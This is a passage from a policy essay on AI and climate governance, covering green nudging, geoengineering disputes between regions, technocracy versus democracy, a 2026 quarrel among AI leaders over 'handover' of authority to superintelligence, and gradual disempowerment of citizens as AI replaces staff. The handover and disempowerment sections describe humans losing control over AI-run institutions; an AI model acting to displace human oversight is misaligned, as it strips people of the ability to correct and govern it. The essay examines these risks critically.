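The best defence of climate nudges is that they mainly protect the people harmed by emissions, so the usual charge of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, mostly doesn't apply. Even John Stuart Mill, who hated paternalism, allowed interference to prevent harm to others. *When is green nudging ethically permissible?* (2023) accepts a green nudge if it works, is cost-effective and prevents environmental harm that outweighs the costs to the people it steers, including their loss of autonomy.

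That shows the aim is legitimate, but a government could pursue it openly with a tax. In *The Ethics of AI-Powered Climate Nudging*, Bartmann (2022) adds conditions for nudging. The people a nudge affects, or their representatives, should be the ones who approve it. A public policy needs a democratic mandate, and anyone should be able to find out how the nudge works. His example is the German town of Schönau, where residents in effect approved their own nudge. They campaigned to take over the local grid and won a vote. The new supplier made green power the default, and households could opt out. By 2006 almost all of them were using it.

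Personalised AI makes the last condition much harder to meet. Everyone in Schönau had the same default, so everyone could see it and argue about it. If a system writes a different message for each of a million people, nobody sees more than a tiny part of what it does. A government could publish the system's goal and let auditors test the system with invented citizens, but that is a weaker check than a public vote on a nudge everyone can see.

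### Two regions that want different temperatures

Countries may disagree about the target even if their governments treat citizens gently. In 2003 Vladimir Putin joked that a couple of degrees of warming would let Russians spend less on fur coats. Solar geoengineering could turn such preferences into conflict. When Katharine Ricke and colleagues simulated it in 2010, the climates of China and India moved away from their historical averages in different directions, so no single level of cooling suited both.

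A simple example shows why a better computer would not resolve this. The North has 50 million people with an average income of $50,000, and it does best at 2.0°C above pre-industrial times. The South has 200 million people who earn $5,000 each and do best at 1.0°C. Both lose income as the temperature moves away from the one they prefer:

loss (% of income) = 4 × (temperature − preferred temperature)²

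The machine knows all of this perfectly and can control the temperature exactly. Its target still depends on the rule that people give it:

| Rule | Target | North's loss | South's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss in dollars | 1.7°C | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Equal percentage losses | 1.5°C | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Smallest average percentage loss per person | 1.2°C | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| What the poorer region prefers | 1.0°C | 4.0% | 0% |

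Counting dollars favours the North, whose economy is two and a half times as large as the South's, while counting people favours the South, which has four times the North's population. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, because the South wins if each person has a vote and the two regions deadlock if each region has one.

An economist might suggest choosing 1.7°C, where the total loss is smallest, and letting one region compensate the other. Which region pays depends on which one has a right to the temperature it prefers. If the South has a right to 1.0°C, the North owes it about $20 billion a year for the extra heat. If the North has a right to 2.0°C, the South owes it about $8 billion a year for the cooling. Either payment leaves the region that receives it exactly as well off as at its preferred temperature, and the region that pays is better off than if the other had insisted on that temperature.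 Measuring the climate can't show which region has the right. That is a judgement about fairness, and people would have to argue about who caused the warming, who can best afford the loss and whether anyone may change a neighbour's climate without permission.

Coeckelbergh discusses a related case, geoengineering that benefits the rich countries using it and harms others. Some harms, such as the loss of an inhabited island, cannot be made good.

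A superintelligence could still narrow the disagreement. It might find a pattern of spraying that gives each region something closer to what it wants, or show that one side has misjudged its own interests. It might even have better arguments about fairness than any human philosopher. But if the South heard those arguments and remained unconvinced, somebody would have to decide whether it must comply anyway. (Lenton and Latour's version of a deliberately managed Gaia also has to deal with who holds the thermostat.)

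### Technocracy or democracy

In *Climate change and the political pathways of AI*, Coeckelbergh and Sætra (2023) place these issues within a dilemma between technocracy (rule by experts) and democracy. They use the idea of critical junctures, periods when a choice sets institutions on a course that is hard to leave. They identify two political pathways for AI and question the assumptions behind each.

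Suppose a ministry buys a system that ranks climate policies. It could take a technocratic path, publishing only the winning policy and telling parliament that science has settled the question. Or it could take a democratic path by publishing all the options and the weights behind the ranking, so that parliament can change the weights and run the system again. The software might be the same in both cases. The technocratic path would eventually reduce the influence of human experts too, because a ministry that trusts the machine more than it trusts voters will probably also trust it more than its own scientists.

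The case for the technocratic path is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Fossil CO2 emissions have risen by about two-thirds since the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and the latest national pledges fall far short of what the lowest-warming path requires. Politicians face an election every few years, but most of the benefits of their climate policies come decades later, and the people who will live with the results cannot vote yet. Democracies already limit a similar temptation to favor the short term by letting central banks set interest rates. Because a machine would never seek re-election, it might weigh long-term interests more fairly than any parliament.

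The record doesn't show that democracy is to blame for slow action on climate change. Emissions within Britain have fallen by about half since 1990 under elected governments, though it also imports more of its goods than it did then. China, a one-party state, produces about a third of the world's fossil CO2, but it also makes most of the world's solar panels, so its record doesn't clearly show that one-party rule is worse for the climate.

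The central bank is also an example of limited delegation. The British government tells the Bank of England what inflation rate to aim for, and Parliament can change the law that gives the bank its powers. On the same terms, people could agree on a climate target and delegate only the means to a machine, which would choose next year's spraying to meet it. Making the target hard to change in an election year could answer most of the argument about short-sighted politicians.

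Free riding is the bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to delegate the target itself. Governments that refuse to sign a treaty with binding cuts would have to sign one that lets a machine impose binding cuts. If they were willing to do that, they could have had the first treaty. If they were not, somebody would have to impose the machine by force. Delegation therefore needs either the cooperation it was supposed to replace or a conquest. (People might also find it impossible to take the power back later.)

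### Would more control repeat the mistake?

Coeckelbergh has a deeper doubt about managing the climate with AI. He suggests that climate change may come from a modern desire to control everything through science and technology. This desire has given humanity "hyper-agency", or so much power over the planet that even the climate is now a human product. If so, using AI to manage the Earth would continue the same pursuit of control and treat forests and oceans as a stock of data. It might be better for both people and the planet if humans tried to control less.

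He offers this as a possibility that needs more discussion, and elsewhere in the same article he calls using AI for the climate an excellent idea. The argument also treats power and control as the same thing. Warming was an unintended side effect of burning coal that people then failed to stop, which looks more like too little control than too much. Ritter notes the same paradox, that people seem enormously powerful yet unable to influence what they cause.

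The worry applies more to some responses than to others. Closing a coal plant is deliberate, but it reduces human interference with the planet, whereas solar geoengineering adds a new kind of interference that somebody must then maintain. In either case, people can't end their influence on the climate simply by leaving it alone, because the warming they have already caused will last.

### The dispute of November 2026

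AI leaders were also arguing about whether people should hand over decisions at all. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, adapted *The Silent Consensus* (2026) from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. He said the AI industry had largely accepted that machines would replace people as the driving force in society, because it thought this inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

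In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes the same outlook among people she met in San Francisco, some of whom call it "handover". She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

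*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should let the machine drive once statistics show it is safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying in February that "life-critical" decisions should go to AI, though he added that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

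Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for handover from his writing and from what other Anthropic leaders had said.

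According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which goes somewhat beyond a slogan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to handover. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as handover is not building superintelligence.

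The companies' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since they all now say that people should govern and all sell systems that do more and more of the work. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful for the climate but hard to apply. Forecasting the wind is clearly a task, and choosing between 1.2°C and 1.7°C is clearly governing. In the earlier monsoon example, however, a single number in the machine's score determined whether farmers lost about a fifth of their rain. An engineer could set that number without noticing that it was a political decision.

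The comparison with self-driving cars leaves out the same thing. A passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination, and other people can take other cars. But everyone on Earth has to share one climate, and the North and the South in the example disagree about what it should be. A perfect safety record would be a good reason to let a machine manage the climate, but the two regions would still have to negotiate the goal.

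## What would happen if people came to depend on it?

Depending on a machine to manage the climate would be dangerous if stopping its use did serious harm before anyone could replace it. That could happen if only constant cooling held the temperature down, if people had forgotten how to do the work, if their institutions no longer needed them, or if a few companies or governments could cut off access. Dependence would not be dangerous in itself, since people already depend on vaccines, power grids and weather satellites.

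### When the cooling stops

Termination shock is the rapid warming that follows if solar geoengineering stops suddenly while greenhouse gas concentrations remain high. The reflective particles fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, and the warming they were masking returns. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) treats the masked warming as an "ecological debt" that grows as long as people keep emitting greenhouse gases and spraying particles.

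Suppose people used spraying to hold warming at 1.5°C while the world followed UNEP's projection of 2.8°C by 2100. By then they would be masking 1.3°C. Climate models agree that a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year cools the Earth by about 0.1°C, according to Lee (2025), so this would take some 13 million tonnes every year. If the spraying stopped, the share of the masked warming that had returned after t years would be roughly:

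share = 1 − 1.25 × e^(−t ÷ 5) + 0.25 × e^(−t)

The formula assumes that about 63% of the particles fall out each year and, as before, that only about the top 70 metres of the sea have to warm.

| Time since spraying stopped | Particles left | Warming that has returned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 0.01°C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.09°C |
| 2 years | 14% | 0.25°C |
| 5 years | 1% | 0.70°C |
| 10 years | 0% | 1.08°C |

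More than a degree in a decade is about five times the pace of warming since 1975. Full climate models give similar results. *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) simulated 25 years of spraying that ended abruptly in 2060. The Earth then warmed by 1.16°C per decade for 20 years, and summers on land warmed by 3.3°C per decade over the first five. The scenario had much higher emissions than the world is now heading for, and McCusker and colleagues found that the level of greenhouse gases mainly determines how fast the warming returns. *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, 2013) compared 11 models, whose results agreed far more closely on temperature than on where rainfall would change.

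However, the table also shows that very little happens in the first few months. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that a shock requires a large amount of cooling that stops suddenly and stays off for many months. Any capable country with spare aircraft could restart the spraying in time. They put the cost at no more than $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year after that, which the United States or China could afford even after losing 70% of its economy. A one-year gap would lose about 20% of the cooling, which would then recover quickly, according to a study cited in SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*

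In this arrangement people would depend heavily on the spraying but much less on the machine that controlled it. If the controller failed, crews could repeat the previous year's injections. At today's emissions the temperature would rise by about 0.02°C a year, so people would have several years to build another controller. Crews could keep spraying only if the aircraft could fly without the machine. Parker and Irvine think that attackers would struggle to destroy hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, but that a cyberattack might disable them all at once.

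Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, are less reassuring, because small yearly risks add up:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

A 1% chance each year becomes 63% over a century. They compared spraying with a very high-emissions future in which nobody sprayed. If the masked warming came back within a few years of a failure, spraying was the better choice only when the yearly chance of failure was below about 0.5%. If it came back over 20 years, the limit rose to 4.5%. At 4.5% a year, failure within a century is almost certain, so a slow exit can make spraying worthwhile even if it is bound to fail. (Part of the reason is that a programme this unreliable would probably fail early, before it was masking much.)

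These limits depend on a speculative estimate that abrupt warming to 3°C would destroy a quarter of the world's output. Estrada and colleagues also assume that nobody ever restarts the spraying, and they set the yearly chance of failure in advance rather than letting governments reduce it as the danger grows. They reason that governments would turn to spraying only after failing to cooperate on emissions, and that such governments are unlikely to run it reliably. That is a strong argument against relying on a treaty, but it does not rule out backup aircraft, because one capable country could restart the spraying in its own interest.

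People could avoid the shock by phasing out the spraying. Parker and Irvine suggest limiting the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade, or one degree every 50 years. In the example above, the phase-out would take 65 years, and continuing emissions would add further warming.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and so the less ready they are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to AI.

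Short experiments support this for people who are still learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that had the answers. Then they took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on the earlier problems, and the assistant had helped some weak solvers avoid exclusion. When they repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap shrank to six percentage points, with scores of 71% and 77%.

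In the second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers scored 65% on the final problems, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as people who worked alone. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker evidence. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for correct answers, so some people may simply have stopped trying.

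Two smaller studies had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those who had AI help were worse at reading and debugging code afterward, and did not finish significantly faster.

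The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is thinner, and most of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI points out possible growths to the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this finding contested, because the patients differed between the two periods and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

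A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. But their results had not improved while they used the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI did better examinations later, but the study included only six doctors.

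None of these people forecast storms or ran a power grid, so the results apply only loosely to those jobs. Weather forecasters are probably the safest group, since they learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. They may have trouble recruiting, however. *Navigating Through Turbulence* (2025) warns that AI may take over the routine forecasting through which beginners have traditionally learned the job.

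Experienced forecasters matter most in weather unlike anything in an AI model's training data. In *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, Mukunda describes a test in which researchers removed all hurricanes of Category 3 and above from a model's training data. When they gave it the conditions that had preceded Category 5 storms, it predicted Category 2 every time. Mukunda also says that weather services are starting to retire their physics-based models. They can't retire all of them yet. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that current AI models still largely rely on physics-based ones for training data and starting conditions.

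Grid operators are closer to Bainbridge's case, since they may go years without a serious emergency. They have probably lost little skill so far, because AI advice in control rooms "is still in its infancy" (*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, 2025). As AI takes over more of the work, they could practise emergencies in simulators, as pilots do.

Regulators look the most exposed. In the earlier rainfall example, it took 36 years to tell whether spraying had weakened a region's rain, so a regulator who approved the plan could retire before learning whether it was a mistake. Leaving the final decision to a human does not solve this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that people rely too much on algorithms even when they keep formal authority.

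A loss of skill is fairly simple to remedy while somebody still has the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about training doctors, recommends bringing back the practice that AI displaced. A climate agency could have its staff write their own assessment of some plans before they see the machine's. This would take time, and a busy agency would be tempted to drop it.

### Would institutions still serve people they did not need?

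*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Governments serve their citizens partly because voters can remove them, and partly because governments depend on people who can refuse to pay taxes, staff offices or obey the law. If AI provided the money and the labour, governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted, even if elections continued. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which often answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

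In a climate agency, the change might go like this:

1. The agency buys an AI system to track emissions and compare policies. The system is better and cheaper than the staff, so the agency does not replace people who retire.
2. After some years nobody there can check the analysis. Ministers have no one to ask for a second opinion, and there are few officials left who could refuse a bad order or expose it.
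3. The system predicts how people will react to each proposal, so the agency holds fewer public hearings.
4. Taxes on AI companies pay for a growing share of the budget. The agency starts to worry more about the companies' electricity supply than about farmers' complaints.
5. Voters elect a government that wants a different policy, but the new minister needs the same system to work out the options and draft the law.

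Nobody in this story has to want the public to lose influence, and each step could save money or improve the analysis.

The argument applies especially well to solar geoengineering, although Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss it. To cut emissions, a government needs millions of households to replace their boilers and towns to accept power lines, so it has to persuade or pay them. Spraying particles takes a few hundred aircraft, so a government that met its temperature target that way would need much less from its citizens.

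One reply is that governments already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working relatives who also vote and pay taxes, and that no society has yet tried to do without the labour of nearly all its people. Norway is a better counterexample, because it earns a lot from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was a democracy long before it found the oil, which suggests that people should strengthen their institutions before they need them for protection.

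*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed a lot of human help, people would keep much of their bargaining power. An agency can also slow the process by law, for example by keeping enough analysts to check the machine's work, holding hearings whatever the system predicts, and drawing its budget from general taxation. These measures would protect the agency better than they would protect the wider economy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

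### Who could cut off access?

Even an agency with skilled staff and loyal politicians could lose access to the machine if somebody else owned it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using equipment that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A few US and Chinese companies train most of the leading models. Governments can use such positions for leverage. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and in March 2025 it briefly suspended the commercial satellite images it had been supplying to Ukraine.

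Companies can change their terms too. When Twitter limited free automated posts in April 2023, the US National Weather Service warned that it could no longer post every alert automatically. Twitter exempted such public services a few weeks later, and people had other ways to get the warnings. An agency that ran its whole forecast on one company's model would be in a weaker position. If an equally good rival charged the same, the most its supplier could add to the bill would be about:

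yearly price rise = cost of switching ÷ years the agency would use the replacement

If switching cost $60 million and the replacement lasted five years, the supplier could charge an extra $12 million a year before the agency would gain by leaving.

Weather centres already have a mild form of this problem. Dueben and colleagues note that AI weather models have always relied on PyTorch and JAX, software packages whose development is led by big technology companies. They want critical parts to stay "inspectable, substitutable, portable and maintainable", and they warn that some valuable weather data may remain private. Both packages are open source, so no company can take back the versions that weather centres already have.

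Public ownership is practical for weather models, which are cheap to run once trained. Running a physics-based model alongside them costs more but improves the daily forecast. Australia's weather bureau found that blending the two kinds of forecast improved overall accuracy, even where the AI model was not the best component (*Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, 2025). In a comparison by the World Meteorological Organization, *WP-MIP* (2026), AI models made highly accurate but unrealistically smooth ten-day forecasts, and hybrid systems benefited from both AI and physics-based modelling.

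The best precedent for avoiding dependence on a single provider is satellite navigation. The European Union, Russia and China each built their own system although they could use the American one. A superintelligence would be much harder to duplicate, since it might need data centres that only a few companies or countries could afford.

### Can people stop, at what cost, and how quickly?

People live safely with many systems they could not easily give up. If deliveries of measles vaccine stopped, most vaccinated people would stay immune while health services found another supplier. A power cut does harm immediately, but after the Iberian blackout of 2025, engineers restored almost all power by the next morning. Several countries run weather satellites and share the data, so losing one would make forecasts worse but not end them.

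In each case people can replace what they have lost before the harm becomes too great. The same comparison gives a test for climate machines, though the times below are only rough judgements:

| What stops | When serious harm could begin | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts, with a physics-based model still running | Little harm | Hours |
| AI forecasts, after the physics-based model has closed | The next big storm | Years |
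| The controller for spraying, if crews can fly without it | Several years | Months |
| Spraying that masks 1.3°C, with spare aircraft | One to two years | Months |
| Spraying that masks 1.3°C, without spare aircraft | One to two years | Several years |

People also need to be able to change their minds. Spare aircraft could keep the spraying going after an accident, but if people discovered that it was ruining the monsoon, stopping safely would still take 65 years. The countries that suffered most might also be unable to end it, because, as Parker and Irvine point out, no single country can stop the spraying if many countries are able to do it. That makes a shock less likely, but it could trap a poor region in a climate that harms it.

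For the same amount of cooling, depending on a machine for inventions is safer than depending on it for continuous control. If a superintelligence designed a cheap sorbent for removing CO2 and then disappeared, people who had the recipe could keep making it, and the CO2 they had already stored would stay out of the air.

An agency could check its answers by switching off the AI for one day a month, having its staff do the work, and measuring how much worse the results were. Nobody could practise switching off a large spraying programme in this way. Parker and Irvine estimate that a programme could stop suddenly without a shock as long as it was masking no more than a few tenths of a degree of warming. People would therefore need to decide before that point whether they could accept taking decades to phase it out.

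## Should plans count on superintelligence arriving in time?

People who expect a superintelligence soon may put less effort into cutting emissions because they think it will solve the problem later. They may also want to build it sooner, with less preparation, because climate change makes waiting seem too dangerous. Both are bets, and rough arithmetic shows the odds at which each is worth taking.

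### What Schmidt and Huang said

At an AI summit in October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and keep pace with its climate goals. Schmidt answered, "We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people are "not organized to do it". He said AI's needs would be a problem, but he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it and having the problem", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. He also said "we're not going to get there through conservation", according to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*.

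Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in September 2026 that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel". But he said that "at no time in history are we better prepared to move to sustainable energy", and advised anyone who wants to "turn a corner on climate change" to "lean into AI". Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), which quotes the interview, points out that he didn't commit to any technology, saying it could be solar, fission, fusion or hydro.

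In these remarks, neither man told governments to stop cutting emissions. They defended letting AI use more energy in return for what it might discover, and they have a decent case on that narrow question. Data centres cause about half a per cent of fossil CO2 emissions, so holding AI back would do little to limit warming. If the world is going to miss its targets anyway, a new source of help could be worth far more than the emissions avoided. Noah Gordon, who wrote the Jacobin article and is critical of Huang, concedes that nobody can fully explain a technology that doesn't exist yet.

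Conventional climate economics has also relied on future inventions. Gordon notes that in 2013 William Nordhaus assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels, and that in the UN climate panel's more recent models, carbon removal grows a thousandfold in two or three decades. An AI optimist can fairly ask why it is acceptable to count on that growth but not on a machine that might bring it about.

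Schmidt's bet has the same weakness as Hassabis's hope for a technical solution, because people too badly organised to cut emissions may also fail to build whatever AI invents. Schmidt's argument also covers only AI's own energy use. Easing cuts in the rest of the economy would extend the bet to the other 99.5% of fossil emissions.

### Does hope for a remedy weaken climate policy?

Mitigation deterrence means that people cut emissions less now because they expect technology to provide a remedy later. Economists call a similar problem in insurance moral hazard. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so takes less care over locking up at night. Most of the research on mitigation deterrence concerns solar geoengineering rather than AI. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving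 strategies* (2021) warns that cutting emissions might feel less urgent if small doses of geoengineering seemed to work.

Expecting one remedy can deter work on others, even if everyone is sensible. In the economic model behind *The Geoengineering Put*, planned spraying reduces the damage that each tonne of CO2 will do, so the carbon tax falls. This makes fossil fuels more attractive and research into clean energy and carbon removal less profitable. In the model's main case, spraying delays removal research until CO2 in the air reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today.

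Experiments on the public are more reassuring. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 2,509 US residents a balanced description of spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, a message about the need to cut emissions, both, or neither, then asked about eight policies, including a carbon tax. None of the messages clearly changed average support for the policies. People who read about spraying became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, perhaps because spraying sounds like a desperate measure.

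Earlier results vary, and the tone of the message seems to matter. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues found that Germans who learned about spraying were willing to pay more for carbon offsets. But in 2019 Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that a very optimistic description, which suggested that people would not have to do much more about climate change, could make Americans less supportive of emission cuts. A more moderate description had no such effect. Altman's promise of "fixing the climate" sounds much closer to the optimistic version.

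Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran the closest test of messages about AI itself in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's environmental benefits, mainly energy savings in buildings, and others a text about its energy use. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about benefits raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points and support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling by 15 points. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies fell by 4 points, which could be due to chance.

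Brodeur and colleagues don't report results on support for emission cuts, so their study can't settle whether hopes for AI deter such cuts. It does show people giving one kind of AI credit for what another does, because participants were more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription after reading about AI that makes buildings efficient.

William Lamb and colleagues included the belief that technology will solve the problem later in their 2020 list of common arguments for delay. Researchers surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in 2024 and found that large parts of the public held beliefs of this kind, according to ScheerPost's *The most dangerous climate argument today isn't denial, it's delay* (2026). A survey can't show whether such beliefs cause people to oppose climate policy or give those who already oppose it an argument to use.

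On this evidence, a single article about a future remedy probably does little harm to public support. The experiments offer only weak reassurance about ministers and investors, whom they didn't test. These people hear such promises for years and can act on them by cancelling a wind farm or approving a gas plant.

### What 15 years of waiting would cost

Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and has two plans to choose from. It can start now and cut emissions in a straight line to zero over 30 years, or it can carry on as before for 15 years while it waits for AI:

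warming while waiting = 0.45°C × (15 × 40 ÷ 1,000) = 0.27°C

If the world waits for the AI before cutting emissions, it will have emitted 600 billion tonnes by the time the AI is due, as much as it would emit over the whole 30 years if it started cutting now.

To be generous to the optimists, assume that if AI delivers, it ends all emissions at once in year 15. If it fails, the world that waited begins its own 30-year cut, 15 years late. Waiting then adds 0.27°C if AI delivers and 0.54°C if it doesn't, while cutting now adds 0.20°C or 0.27°C. The table weights these figures by the chance that AI delivers:

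| Chance that AI delivers | Expected warming, cutting now | Expected warming, waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27°C | 0.54°C |
| 10% | 0.26°C | 0.51°C |
| 50% | 0.24°C | 0.41°C |
| 90% | 0.21°C | 0.30°C |
| 100% | 0.20°C | 0.27°C |

Waiting leaves the Earth warmer even when success is certain, because ending emissions in year 15 does nothing about the CO2 already in the air. A believer could reply that cutting emissions early costs a lot of money, and that a superintelligence might take the CO2 back out cheaply. If p is the chance that it does, the most that people should pay to avoid a tonne now is:

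worth paying = (1 − p) × lasting damage + p × (damage before removal + cost of removal)

Say a tonne does $200 of damage if it stays in the air for good, and $40 of that comes before the AI could remove it. Say also that removal will cost $40 a tonne, a small fraction of what capturing CO2 from the air costs now. (All three numbers are only for illustration.) The formula becomes:

worth paying = $200 − $120 × p

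Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in time should pay up to $140 to avoid a tonne of emissions now. At 90% the limit falls to $92. Even someone who is certain should pay up to $80, because the tonne would still do damage before it was removed, and removing it would still cost money.

Many emission cuts cost less than that. In 2022 the UN's climate panel estimated that measures costing up to $100 a tonne could cut emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030, and that more than half of that reduction would cost less than $20 a tonne. On these figures, even a firm believer in AI should want governments to make most of those cuts.

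Belief that a superintelligence will help in time matters more for expensive measures. An emissions cut that costs $120 a tonne is worthwhile unless the chance of that help is above two-thirds, while one that costs $180 is worthwhile only if the chance is below one in six. So a person who expects a superintelligence can reasonably oppose some climate policies that a sceptic would support. Spending that makes later cuts cheaper, as early subsidies for solar panels did, is an exception because it is worth more than the tonnes it saves at the time.

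It is also easy to overestimate p, since several things have to go right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence arrives within 15 years, then a 70% chance that it does what people want, an 80% chance that it finds a cheap remedy and a 70% chance that people build the remedy on a large enough scale in time:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

Each guess is fairly optimistic, but together they give less than one chance in three. In *Don't Wait for AI to "Fix" the Climate Crisis*, Heiman (2026) worries most about construction. Even if people knew how to build a hyper-efficient nuclear reactor, she writes, they would need decades to develop the infrastructure and expertise to use it. A superintelligence with robots might build much faster, but a plan that assumes this depends on one more uncertain condition.

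### How soon could it arrive?

One prominent group of forecasters now expects very capable AI much sooner than it did in the summer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would be close to a superintelligence as defined in this report.

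Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

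They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Some extend recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Others also allow for AI speeding up its own development.

These forecasts have moved a lot this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had brought forward his date for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. They have not yet managed to explain the surprise that followed in November. The changes are a response to real evidence, but a forecast that can shift this much in three months isn't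 a good foundation for a 15-year energy plan.

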